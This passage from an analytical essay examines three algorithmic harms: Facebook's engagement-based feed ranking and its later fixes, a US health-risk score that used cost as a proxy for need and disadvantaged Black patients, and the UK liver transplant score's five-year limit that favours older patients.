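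Political parties told Facebook that they had already adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative, according to a report by two researchers in April 2019. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their attacks, however, and the Polish figure is one team's guess. The firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain much of the rise.

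If the parties were right, this harm was emergent, and Facebook's testing was badly suited to finding it. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested the scale three times on a subset of users before launch. The parties were unlikely to rewrite their posts for so few readers, so their shift to negative campaigning would have started only after launch.

Outsiders could see part of the pattern. About fourteen months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reasonably cautioned that such articles might have risen for reasons other than the algorithm.

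### The remedies and what became of them

Facebook's staff also proposed changes to the ranking, and the company adopted several. Articles by Hagey and Horwitz and by Merrill and Oremus give reasons for most of its decisions on these proposals.

| Date | Proposal | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions | Adopted; extent and effect unclear | To reduce content that gives people negative experiences |
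| April 2019 | Limit "deep reshares", which reach people who are not friends or followers of the original poster | A related demotion adopted in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia | Effective against inflammatory content; meant for crises |
| July 2019 | Count several emoji reactions as one like, or as nothing | Delayed; worldwide version declined at the last minute | Caution about treating emotions differently |
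| Late 2019 | Lower the angry reaction's weight, or remove the button | Declined at the time | None reported |
| Spring 2020 | Stop rewarding civic and health posts for predicted later reshares and comments | Adopted | Less false content in early tests |
| April 2020 | Do the same for other kinds of post | Declined as a broad change | Possible loss of MSI |
| July 2020 | Give the angry reaction no weight | Adopted that autumn | Link to bad content; users disliked receiving it |
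| January 2021 | Cap the weight of live video at 60 times, down from as much as 600 | Adopted as an emergency measure | The riot at the US Capitol |

The two proposals of spring 2020 concerned a part of the formula that staff called "downstream MSI". If the software calculated that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on a post or share it again, it ranked the post higher for the person at the start. Someone might therefore see a false story near the top of her feed because strangers would probably comment on it or reshare it once she passed it on.

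Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed several fixes to Zuckerberg, including removing downstream MSI more widely. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he did not think they could "go broad" with the removal. He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Staff had by then questioned for well over a year whether MSI measured anything meaningful, but Zuckerberg was still using it to decide whether to launch their fix.

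Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, describes a month-long trial in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. The trial compared three changes: slowing posts that were spreading quickly through a chain of reshares, demoting posts after the second reshare, and removing downstream MSI for all content. Staff thought these changes were easier to defend than judging individual posts. They also knew that the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in these countries, so a remedy limited to civic content would not reach those posts.

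Some adopted remedies may not have worked. Facebook demoted a suspect post by cutting its score, often in half. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved. This was closer to a malfunction than a side effect, because the demotion failed to do what its engineers had built it to do.

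### The angry reaction: from five likes to none

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions, including "angry", alongside the "like" button. From 2017 it counted each reaction as five likes in ranking posts. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger response. It also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to use. Publicly, it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted for "a little more than likes".

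The weight of the angry reaction fell in three steps, which Merrill and Oremus date from the documents:

- In 2018 it went from five likes to four, along with all the other reactions.
- Early in 2020 it went to one and a half, again along with the others.
- In September 2020 Facebook decided to set it at zero, while "love" became worth two likes.

Zuckerberg had once suggested in a public comment that people use the angry face to show that they disliked something. Anyone who did so got more similar posts, because the software counted the click as interest.

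In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. The proposal that circulated that July also covered "wow" and "haha", which were more common on toxic posts and misinformation too. An employee called it an easy fix that would raise fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments, which was technically hard. But it required senior people to accept different values for different emotions, and the company turned down the worldwide version at the last minute. Staff had also argued that anger was a core human emotion and that posts provoking it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

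The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's headline about five points for anger. "Love" also earned five points, and people used it 25 to 30 times as often. An internal document from 2020 gives weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry reactions. At five points each, the angry reactions would have supplied about 2.1 billion points, less than 2 per cent of the total from these three buttons. The formula did not single out anger, and most posts would have ranked about the same without the angry button. But angry reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of post and could greatly affect how those posts ranked. Comments and reshares probably did more than angry reactions to spread divisive posts, since one substantial comment was worth six angry reactions in the original scale.

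By 2020, further research had found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. A July 2020 document shows that staff had also asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 was more "externally defendable", and then settled on 0. According to Metz, an internal post of 15 September said the change was expected around 1 October.

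After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. They give no figures for these improvements, and some of the improvement may have come from other changes, because the same update also adjusted other weights and stopped counting single-character comments. They report no measured effect for the weights of 4 and 1.5.

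### Meta's reply

Parts of Facebook's defence hold up well. The company's spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the formula kept changing in response to research and feedback. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from around October 2021, Facebook defended its original reason for the change, saying that internal and external research had shown that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being. It also conceded a mild version of the complaint, that the change made people more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

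The memo argues that polarization in the United States began decades before social media and that polarization had fallen in some countries where social media use was high. The political scientists Petersen and Bor (2021) also disputed the idea that Facebook was making people angrier. The chronological-feed experiments of the 2020 election are consistent with this view, since they found no effect on political attitudes after three months. But they took place around the time that Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, so they cannot show what effect the 2018 feed had. These arguments address the broader claim that Facebook polarized the country. Peretti and the data scientists had complained that Facebook was rewarding divisive posts, which can be true even if the country's divisions have other causes.

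In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, objected to how journalists had read the documents. He called it "just plain false" that Facebook did research and then systematically ignored inconvenient findings. He accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotations, and argued that a company may reasonably reject a researcher's idea if the trade-offs are worse than the benefit. A Meta data analyst made a similar complaint to a Tennessee jury in 2026, saying that people had misrepresented research from a "famous leak" (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

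Clegg is right that Facebook did not ignore its researchers, since it adopted at least part of most of the proposals in the table. Haugen's collection is also one person's selection. Outsiders can check quotations against more than 800 of the documents in FBarchive, a search tool that Harvard opened to the public in October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource, but cannot see what she left behind. The argument from trade-offs is weaker. It describes the April 2020 decision accurately but does little to explain why angry reactions carried extra weight for three years, since cutting that weight to zero did not measurably reduce activity on Facebook.

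The company kept changing the ranking after the period covered by the leaked documents. In August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

Court filings from 2025 and 2026 are more relevant to the well-being claim than to the ranking weights. *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (Dawn, 2025) reports on a filing by American school districts about a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The filing alleges that Meta called off further work. A Meta spokesman said the study's method was flawed. The study tested giving up Facebook altogether, so it cannot show whether the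 2018 ranking change made people feel worse. *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* (Duffy, 2026) describes another set of filings, which includes a proposal from autumn 2018 for a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use. Meta never carried out the audit, but said that other research had led it to add parental controls and safer defaults for teenagers.

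### When "nobody intended this" stopped being a full description

When Facebook launched the change in January 2018, it was fair to say that nobody intended the harm. An employee had foreseen the problem, but only as a possibility, and the company had announced that it would demote posts that baited people into commenting. By November 2018 a researcher had data on the problem, and by the summer of 2019 staff had evidence from several countries and some specific remedies. These memos establish what researchers knew but not what the people who controlled the ranking knew, and most of the names are blacked out.

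The best-supported date for when Facebook began accepting some of the harm to protect a metric is April 2020. Stepanov's memo records that the chief executive had heard about the spread of false and divisive posts and about a remedy that had reduced false content in early tests, and that he would not launch the remedy widely if it materially reduced MSI. He presumably still did not want the harm, and the downstream part of the formula worked the same way for most posts in May 2020 as it had in March.

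The date could arguably be the second half of 2019, when someone rejected the worldwide change to the emoji weights. By then the company had a finding and an easy proposed fix, and had decided not to use it. But the recorded reason was reluctance to rank human emotions, and nobody had yet shown that the fix would work. The evidence for April 2020 is also limited. It is one employee's account of a meeting, it covers only one part of MSI, and it says that Zuckerberg was willing to test the change. A fuller record of that meeting, or of who rejected the emoji proposal and what they had read, could move the date earlier or later.

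## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals used a risk score to choose patients for extra care. Researchers could compare the score with its inputs and with the patients' medical records. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Yet the score did well at predicting how much each patient's care would cost, which is what its developers had trained it to do.

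The researchers did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its health-services division, Optum. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### What the score was for and what it predicted

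Hospitals used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health needs a team of dedicated nurses, extra appointment slots and other help. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to give the places to the patients who would benefit most. It is difficult to estimate how much a programme would help each person, so hospitals usually assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and then only have to predict who those patients are.

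A developer who builds such a predictor has to choose a label, the quantity that the model learns to predict from past examples. No database has a column for "health needs", so the developer of this score chose a patient's total medical spending over the coming year. The model was thus coded to predict cost, although its stated purpose was to find patients with complex needs. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

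The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received some background data and considered whether to enrol them.

Cost was a fairly natural thing to predict. The programmes are partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Universities, non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

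### Calibration on cost and on health

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If R is the score and Y the outcome, this means:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here E stands for the average. The equation can hold for one outcome and fail for another, so Obermeyer and colleagues tested it on both cost and health. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

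| Outcome | Position on the score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the following year | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the following year | Top 5 per cent | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost. Black patients cost 3 or 4 per cent more than White patients at these two positions, so someone who checked only cost could reasonably have called the score unbiased. But it was badly calibrated for health. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients.

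Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients. These measurements are a useful check on diagnoses because people who get less care may have illnesses that no doctor has recorded. The researchers used earlier research on diabetes severity and mortality to calculate that the difference in severity implied a 30 per cent difference in the death rate, but they did not count deaths among these patients.

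The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Earlier research suggests several reasons, including difficulty keeping appointments because of transport, jobs and child care, low trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The study did not measure how much each contributed.

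An auditor who compared only average scores would have seen no disadvantage for Black patients. Their average score in the sample was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for White patients, and their care cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active illnesses against 1.20, so their scores should have been higher still.

### Two equally ill patients

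In this invented example, Ellen and Ruth have the same four chronic conditions. Ellen lives near the hospital and sees a specialist for each condition, and her care costs $8,000 per condition per year. Ruth can't easily leave work and often misses appointments, so her care costs $6,400 per condition per year. The hospital automatically identifies anyone whose predicted cost is above $30,000. The software's predictions are perfect, to make the case as favourable to it as possible.

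| | Ellen | Ruth | Ruth, if she develops a fifth condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted cost | $32,000 | $25,600 | $32,000 |
| Actual cost | $32,000 | $25,600 | $32,000 |
| Automatically identified? | Yes | No | Yes |

Ruth needs the programme at least as much as Ellen does, but her low spending keeps her below the threshold. She would probably still be above the 55th percentile, so her place would depend on her doctor. To get the same score as Ellen, Ruth would have to become sicker than her. Their costs would then be the same, but Ruth would have five conditions and Ellen four, which is roughly the pattern in the hospital's data.

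The usual engineering improvements would not help Ruth. The predictions in the table are already exact, and more data would only bring a real model closer to them. Leaving race out of the inputs would not help either, because the costs that the model learns to predict already reflect the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues write that under these conditions an accurate prediction of cost is necessarily biased on health.

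Cost was a skewed measure of need before anyone used it as a target, so the harm didn't depend on anyone gaming the score or pushing it to an extreme. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't explain this case very well. The harm also differs from the lorry problem in Tremuson, which appeared only once many drivers followed the same advice. A developer with access to health records could have made the same comparison as the researchers and found the problem before selling the product.

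### How many patients the bias affected

The study's best-known result is that removing the gap would raise the Black share of patients automatically identified for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Both figures are percentages of the selected group, though the abstract's phrase "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" sounds like the chance that a Black patient gets a place.

The figure comes from a simulation. The researchers compared the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation moves only Black patients above the threshold, although some sick White patients presumably also scored below it. It also uses each patient's actual number of conditions, which no hospital knows in advance.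 The figure therefore shows how large the gap in health was, but does not predict what a better algorithm would do.

### Changing the label

To get a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their labels, and none used race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the researchers calculated what share of the whole population's costs and illnesses the patients it ranked in the top 3 per cent accounted for.

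| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Choosing the illness label instead of the total-cost label almost doubled the Black share, to 26.7 per cent, which is still well short of 46.5 per cent. As expected, the illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, but it found almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model did.

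Total cost was a questionable label even for a programme whose only purpose was to cut spending. According to the researchers, care programmes save money mostly by preventing medical crises, while they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The savings would therefore have to come from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the avoidable-cost model was better than the total-cost model at finding the patients who would have them. The patients it selected were also sicker, and more of them were Black.

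Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the score's bias, but they corrected little or none of it. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had filled the same number of places at each score level by picking patients at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. Some of the doctors' decisions also depended on administrative rules, such as whether the patient lived in a nursing home.

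### The manufacturer's test

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis and took no money from it. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The company and the researchers then changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same patients, inputs (still without race) and training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. The test shows that the manufacturer could remove most of the bias, by this measure, without new data or a new type of model. It used existing data, so it does not show that any patient got a place in a programme as a result. Obermeyer and colleagues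 hoped the company would include the improvement in a later version, but gave no date.

### Which part of the specification it met

UnitedHealth responded publicly that the study had confirmed the cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did meet that part of its specification, the coded objective. But the hospital was using the score to choose patients for a programme meant for people with complex health needs, and the score did not meet that part of the specification for many of the hospital's Black patients.

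Optum also disputed which purpose the model should be judged by. It told Healthcare Finance News that the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions were "misleading", as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It said the cost prediction was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. If a vendor sells a cost prediction and a hospital treats it as a measure of need, some of the fault does lie with the hospital. But patients above the 97th percentile were selected automatically, and below it the doctors' judgment changed the result very little. Optum had also sold the product to hospitals for assessing patients' health risks, so it had reason to expect this use.

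The harm was a side effect, since nobody seems to have wanted it. Classifying the case as biased output would be correct but would not record the cause, which was the use of cost as the label. Somebody chose that label, so the case is also a design choice if the people who chose it knew what it would do. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Nothing in the study suggests that the manufacturer had connected this with its own score, and Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that such biases can arise "inadvertently". The company did know once it had repeated the analysis, which it did before the paper appeared in October 2019.

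On 25 October 2019 the heads of New York's health and financial services departments told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Their letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", as FOX 5 New York reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

### Vendors and rules since 2019

Other vendors had reason to check their own products, and in 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman tested its MARA risk models for racial bias with metrics similar to those in the study. The MARA models do not use a patient's earlier costs as an input, because Milliman did not want unnecessary treatment caused by poor care to inflate the scores. Removing that input is different from changing the label, because the model can still learn to predict future costs from diagnoses. If it does so accurately, Ruth's score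 will still be too low.

New York extended its approach in 2024 with guidance for insurers that use AI. According to Newsday, an insurer that finds a disproportionate impact on a demographic group must look for a less biased alternative. The three-label experiment is a good example of such a search, since the avoidable-cost model selected more Black patients and was also better at finding preventable spending. But the guidance covers only insurers, so a hospital choosing patients for a care programme would not have to follow it.

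Federal rules have dealt with hospitals and software developers separately. For hospitals, the main rule is a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. One provision applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explained that the term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart. A score that prompts doctors to consider patients for a programme would probably count.

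Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. They had until 1 May 2025 to comply, but the American College of Radiology noted that shifting priorities and a reorganisation at the Department of Health and Human Services had made it unclear how the department would enforce the rule. That October a federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remain in force, and these include the one on decision tools.

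In December 2023 HHS issued a rule called HTI-1, which required developers to disclose information about predictive algorithms in certified health-records software. HHS (2023) described the requirements as the first of their kind and said that certified software supports care at more than 96 per cent of American hospitals. Developers had to supply 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its training data, its performance and the process used to make it fair, according to Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's output and intended use among the required details. A hospital told that a tool predicted next year's medical cost and was intended to find patients who need more care would have had a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. It would still have needed health records to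 measure the effect on Black patients, and a risk score that ran outside the certified software might not have come with this information.

HHS has since reversed this policy. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes these disclosure requirements from 28 December, along with a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. HHS did this partly because developers said most clinical users had not engaged with the disclosures. That is plausible, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 items about a risk score, though the staff who choose the software might. Hospitals will still be liable for discriminating through a score, but from 28 December developers will no longer have to disclose how the score works to be certified. A hospital that wants to know which label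 the model predicts will have to ask, preferably before signing the contract.

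## The UK liver score that gives older patients priority

American hospitals chose patients by the expected cost of their care, a poor proxy for need. The score that ranks British patients for liver transplants fits its stated purpose much better. It predicts how much longer each patient would live with a new liver than without one, but it counts only the first five years. Older patients therefore tend to rank above younger ones who are equally ill and would probably gain more years in total.

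NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and that each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need. NHSBT expected the change to increase the years of life gained from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

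These aims can conflict. The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped NHSBT consult patients, says the health service considered three principles. Ranking by need gives priority to the sickest patients, while ranking by utility gives priority to those who would live longest after a transplant. The health service chose benefit, the difference a transplant makes to survival, as a compromise between the two.

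### How the score works

When a suitable liver becomes available, software calculates a score for each eligible adult on the national list. The calculation uses 21 measures of the patient and seven of the donor (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025, *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*). One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after receiving this liver. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, then to the next if the first declines.

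The British Liver Trust describes the score to patients as the difference between their chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. Published scores are in days, however, because the calculation adds up the chances of being alive on each day of the five years. Let S₁(t) be the probability that the patient is alive t days after receiving the liver, and S₀(t) the probability that the patient is alive on the same day without it. Then:

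TBS = [S₁(1) + S₁(2) + … + S₁(1826)] − [S₀(1) + S₀(2) + … + S₀(1826)]

Each bracket is the number of days the patient is expected to live over the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826. A patient who would live another 40 years after the transplant gets no more credit than one who would live another six.

The models are regressions, formulas that statisticians fit to the records of past patients. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, call the score "AI" in the sense that its developers derived it from data and that it is too complex for a doctor or patient to calculate mentally. A reader of their essay replied that calling this kind of regression AI is itself a sort of snake oil. Whether harm from the score can count as an AI incident also depends on how "AI system" is defined. A definition that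 covers any software making predictions from a model fitted to data would include the score, but one limited to more complex machine learning would not.

The score decides only some transplants. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed go on separate lists, and patients with certain less common conditions are ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, counts 6,623 transplants since the scheme began. Patients picked by the score received 2,389 of these transplants, a little over a third.

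### Why older patients score higher

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) modelled the scores of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease assessed by the Edinburgh transplant unit since 2002. It compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49. The two groups were equally ill by three standard measures, including UKELD, the UK's severity score, which doctors calculate from a few blood tests. The median UKELD was 56 in both groups.

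| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Median predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Median predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Difference between these two medians | 1,336 days | 712 days |
| Median Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The third row is only an illustration, because a patient with the median value for one prediction may not have the median value for the other. It is still close to the actual median scores and helps locate the cause of the gap. The older group's advantage in that row is 624 days, of which 598 come from the predictions without a transplant and 26 from the predictions with one.

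Narayanan and colleagues explain that the second row varies so little because about 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant. Almost every group therefore has an expected survival of around four and a half years within the limit. The score depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, so it is close to a ranking by need, although predicting survival after the transplant was supposed to be the main reason for replacing the old system.

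In this simplified example, the limit reverses the order of two patients. Their survival without a transplant roughly follows the medians above, and the figures for their survival with one are invented.

| | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 0.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 13 years | 35 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 12.3 years | 32.6 years |
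| Gain within five years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Gain within ten years | 9.3 years | 7.6 years |

The younger patient would gain 20 more years than the older one but ranks below him. Extending the limit to ten years would not change this. She would rank first only if the score counted about 15 years. Real patients' survival is less predictable. Some older patients die between the fifth and tenth years, so a ten-year limit would probably narrow the real gap by more than the table suggests.

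In Attia and colleagues' model, older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough that they were likely to be offered a liver. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to score that high. Neither the American system nor Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, gave priority by age.

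These are modelled scores from one unit, combined with synthetic data, and don't show who received a liver. Attia and colleagues also warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. One likely problem is that the sickest patients often got a transplant quickly under the old rules, so nobody knows how long they would have lived without one. If the model overestimates how long younger patients would live without a transplant, their scores would be too low even under a five-year limit.

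There is a good argument for treating the 65-year-old first. Without a transplant he will probably die within a year, whereas the 30-year-old has more than two years in which another liver may become available. Comparing their lifetime gains from a single liver ignores the possibility that she gets another in time and both live. But the argument depends on her receiving a later offer, and under this score she may have to become much sicker first.

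### What happened to deaths on the waiting list

The developers simulated the score before its launch, and NHSBT expected it to reduce deaths among patients waiting for a transplant. It seems to have done so in its first two years. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, that patients survived longer after joining the list, and that survival after transplants did not get worse. NHSBT's later figures are less impressive.

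| Year of joining the list | Died or became too ill within a year | Received a transplant within a year | Still on the list after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 to 2016/17 | 10–11% | 65–71% | 14–19% |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

When the years are pooled, including the first half of 2024/25, the share of patients who died or became too ill within a year fell from 10.9 per cent before the scheme to 8.6 per cent after it began. But the two-year figure was 12 per cent for patients who joined in 2022/23 and 13 per cent for those who joined in the first half of 2023/24, within the range of 12 to 14 per cent seen before the scheme. Some recent patients may therefore have died later instead of being saved.

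Factors other than the score could help explain both the improvement and its decline. The pandemic disrupted transplants, and the share of patients who got one within a year has stayed about ten percentage points lower since. Deaths might have been even higher under the old rules. But the UK began sharing livers nationally on the day it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that this alone could have helped very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

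The results by age are clearer. Attia and colleagues report that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and that death rates became equal across the age range. Older patients had presumably died more often before, so the scheme may have corrected one inequality while creating another. NHS Blood and Transplant found a significant change in the ages of people receiving transplants, although the median age of adults joining the waiting list hardly changed. This suggests that the allocation caused the change, rather than a shift in who needed a liver.

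Younger patients have waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, which cites a BBC report on NHS figures. In 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

NHSBT denied that younger patients had no chance. In a statement that Narayanan and colleagues added to their essay, it said that the score had allocated livers to 133 people aged 17 to 39 over three financial years, and that another 285 in that age group had received livers by other routes. These numbers disprove Trivedi's claim if it is taken literally. Since the score allocates roughly 320 livers a year, people under 40 got perhaps one in seven of them. About a quarter of adults who join the list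 are under 46, so one in seven is not obviously out of proportion. But the counts don't show how ill the 133 had to become or how long they waited.

### The cancer patients

The score had a separate problem with patients who had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common primary liver cancer. In a Lancet report, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised predictions that made little medical sense. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the waiting-list model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival lowers the score, and cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic.

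This probably happened because the developers fitted separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, using different data. The cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other respects. Each formula might look reasonable alone, and the absurdity appears only when someone enters the same patient into both. Narayanan and colleagues compare this to a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did have better outcomes in the data, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care, but using the model to decide who got intensive care would have been disastrous.

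Whether this was a malfunction depends on how long cancer patients survived without transplants. The coded objective was to rank patients by days gained, which requires accurate predictions for both groups. If cancer patients died sooner than the model predicted, the error made the ranking depart from the objective, which was a malfunction even though the software ran correctly. If they survived as long as predicted, their low priority was at least partly justified. A reader of the essay argued for this second possibility, citing a reply in The Lancet in which Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns.

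NHSBT's fix supports calling the problem a malfunction. In October 2022, some months before the Lancet report, NHSBT updated the estimates in the formulas but did not change the five-year objective. In April 2025, seven patient groups still wanted to know whether the correction had worked, according to the joint statement in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). New estimates could not have fixed the age effect, because even perfectly accurate five-year predictions would give too little credit to patients who would live for decades.

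The liver scheme also had a more ordinary malfunction in September 2019. While updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, NHSBT accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that affected which patients appeared in the rankings. NHSBT removed the change after eight days.

### Objections to predicting at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and Barocas had already argued that basing decisions about people on predictions, as this type of system does, has recurring flaws and that institutions should in many cases stop doing it. One flaw is the use of a poor proxy, which they call a mismatch between target and construct. The liver score uses survival within five years (the target) as a proxy for survival over a lifetime (the construct).

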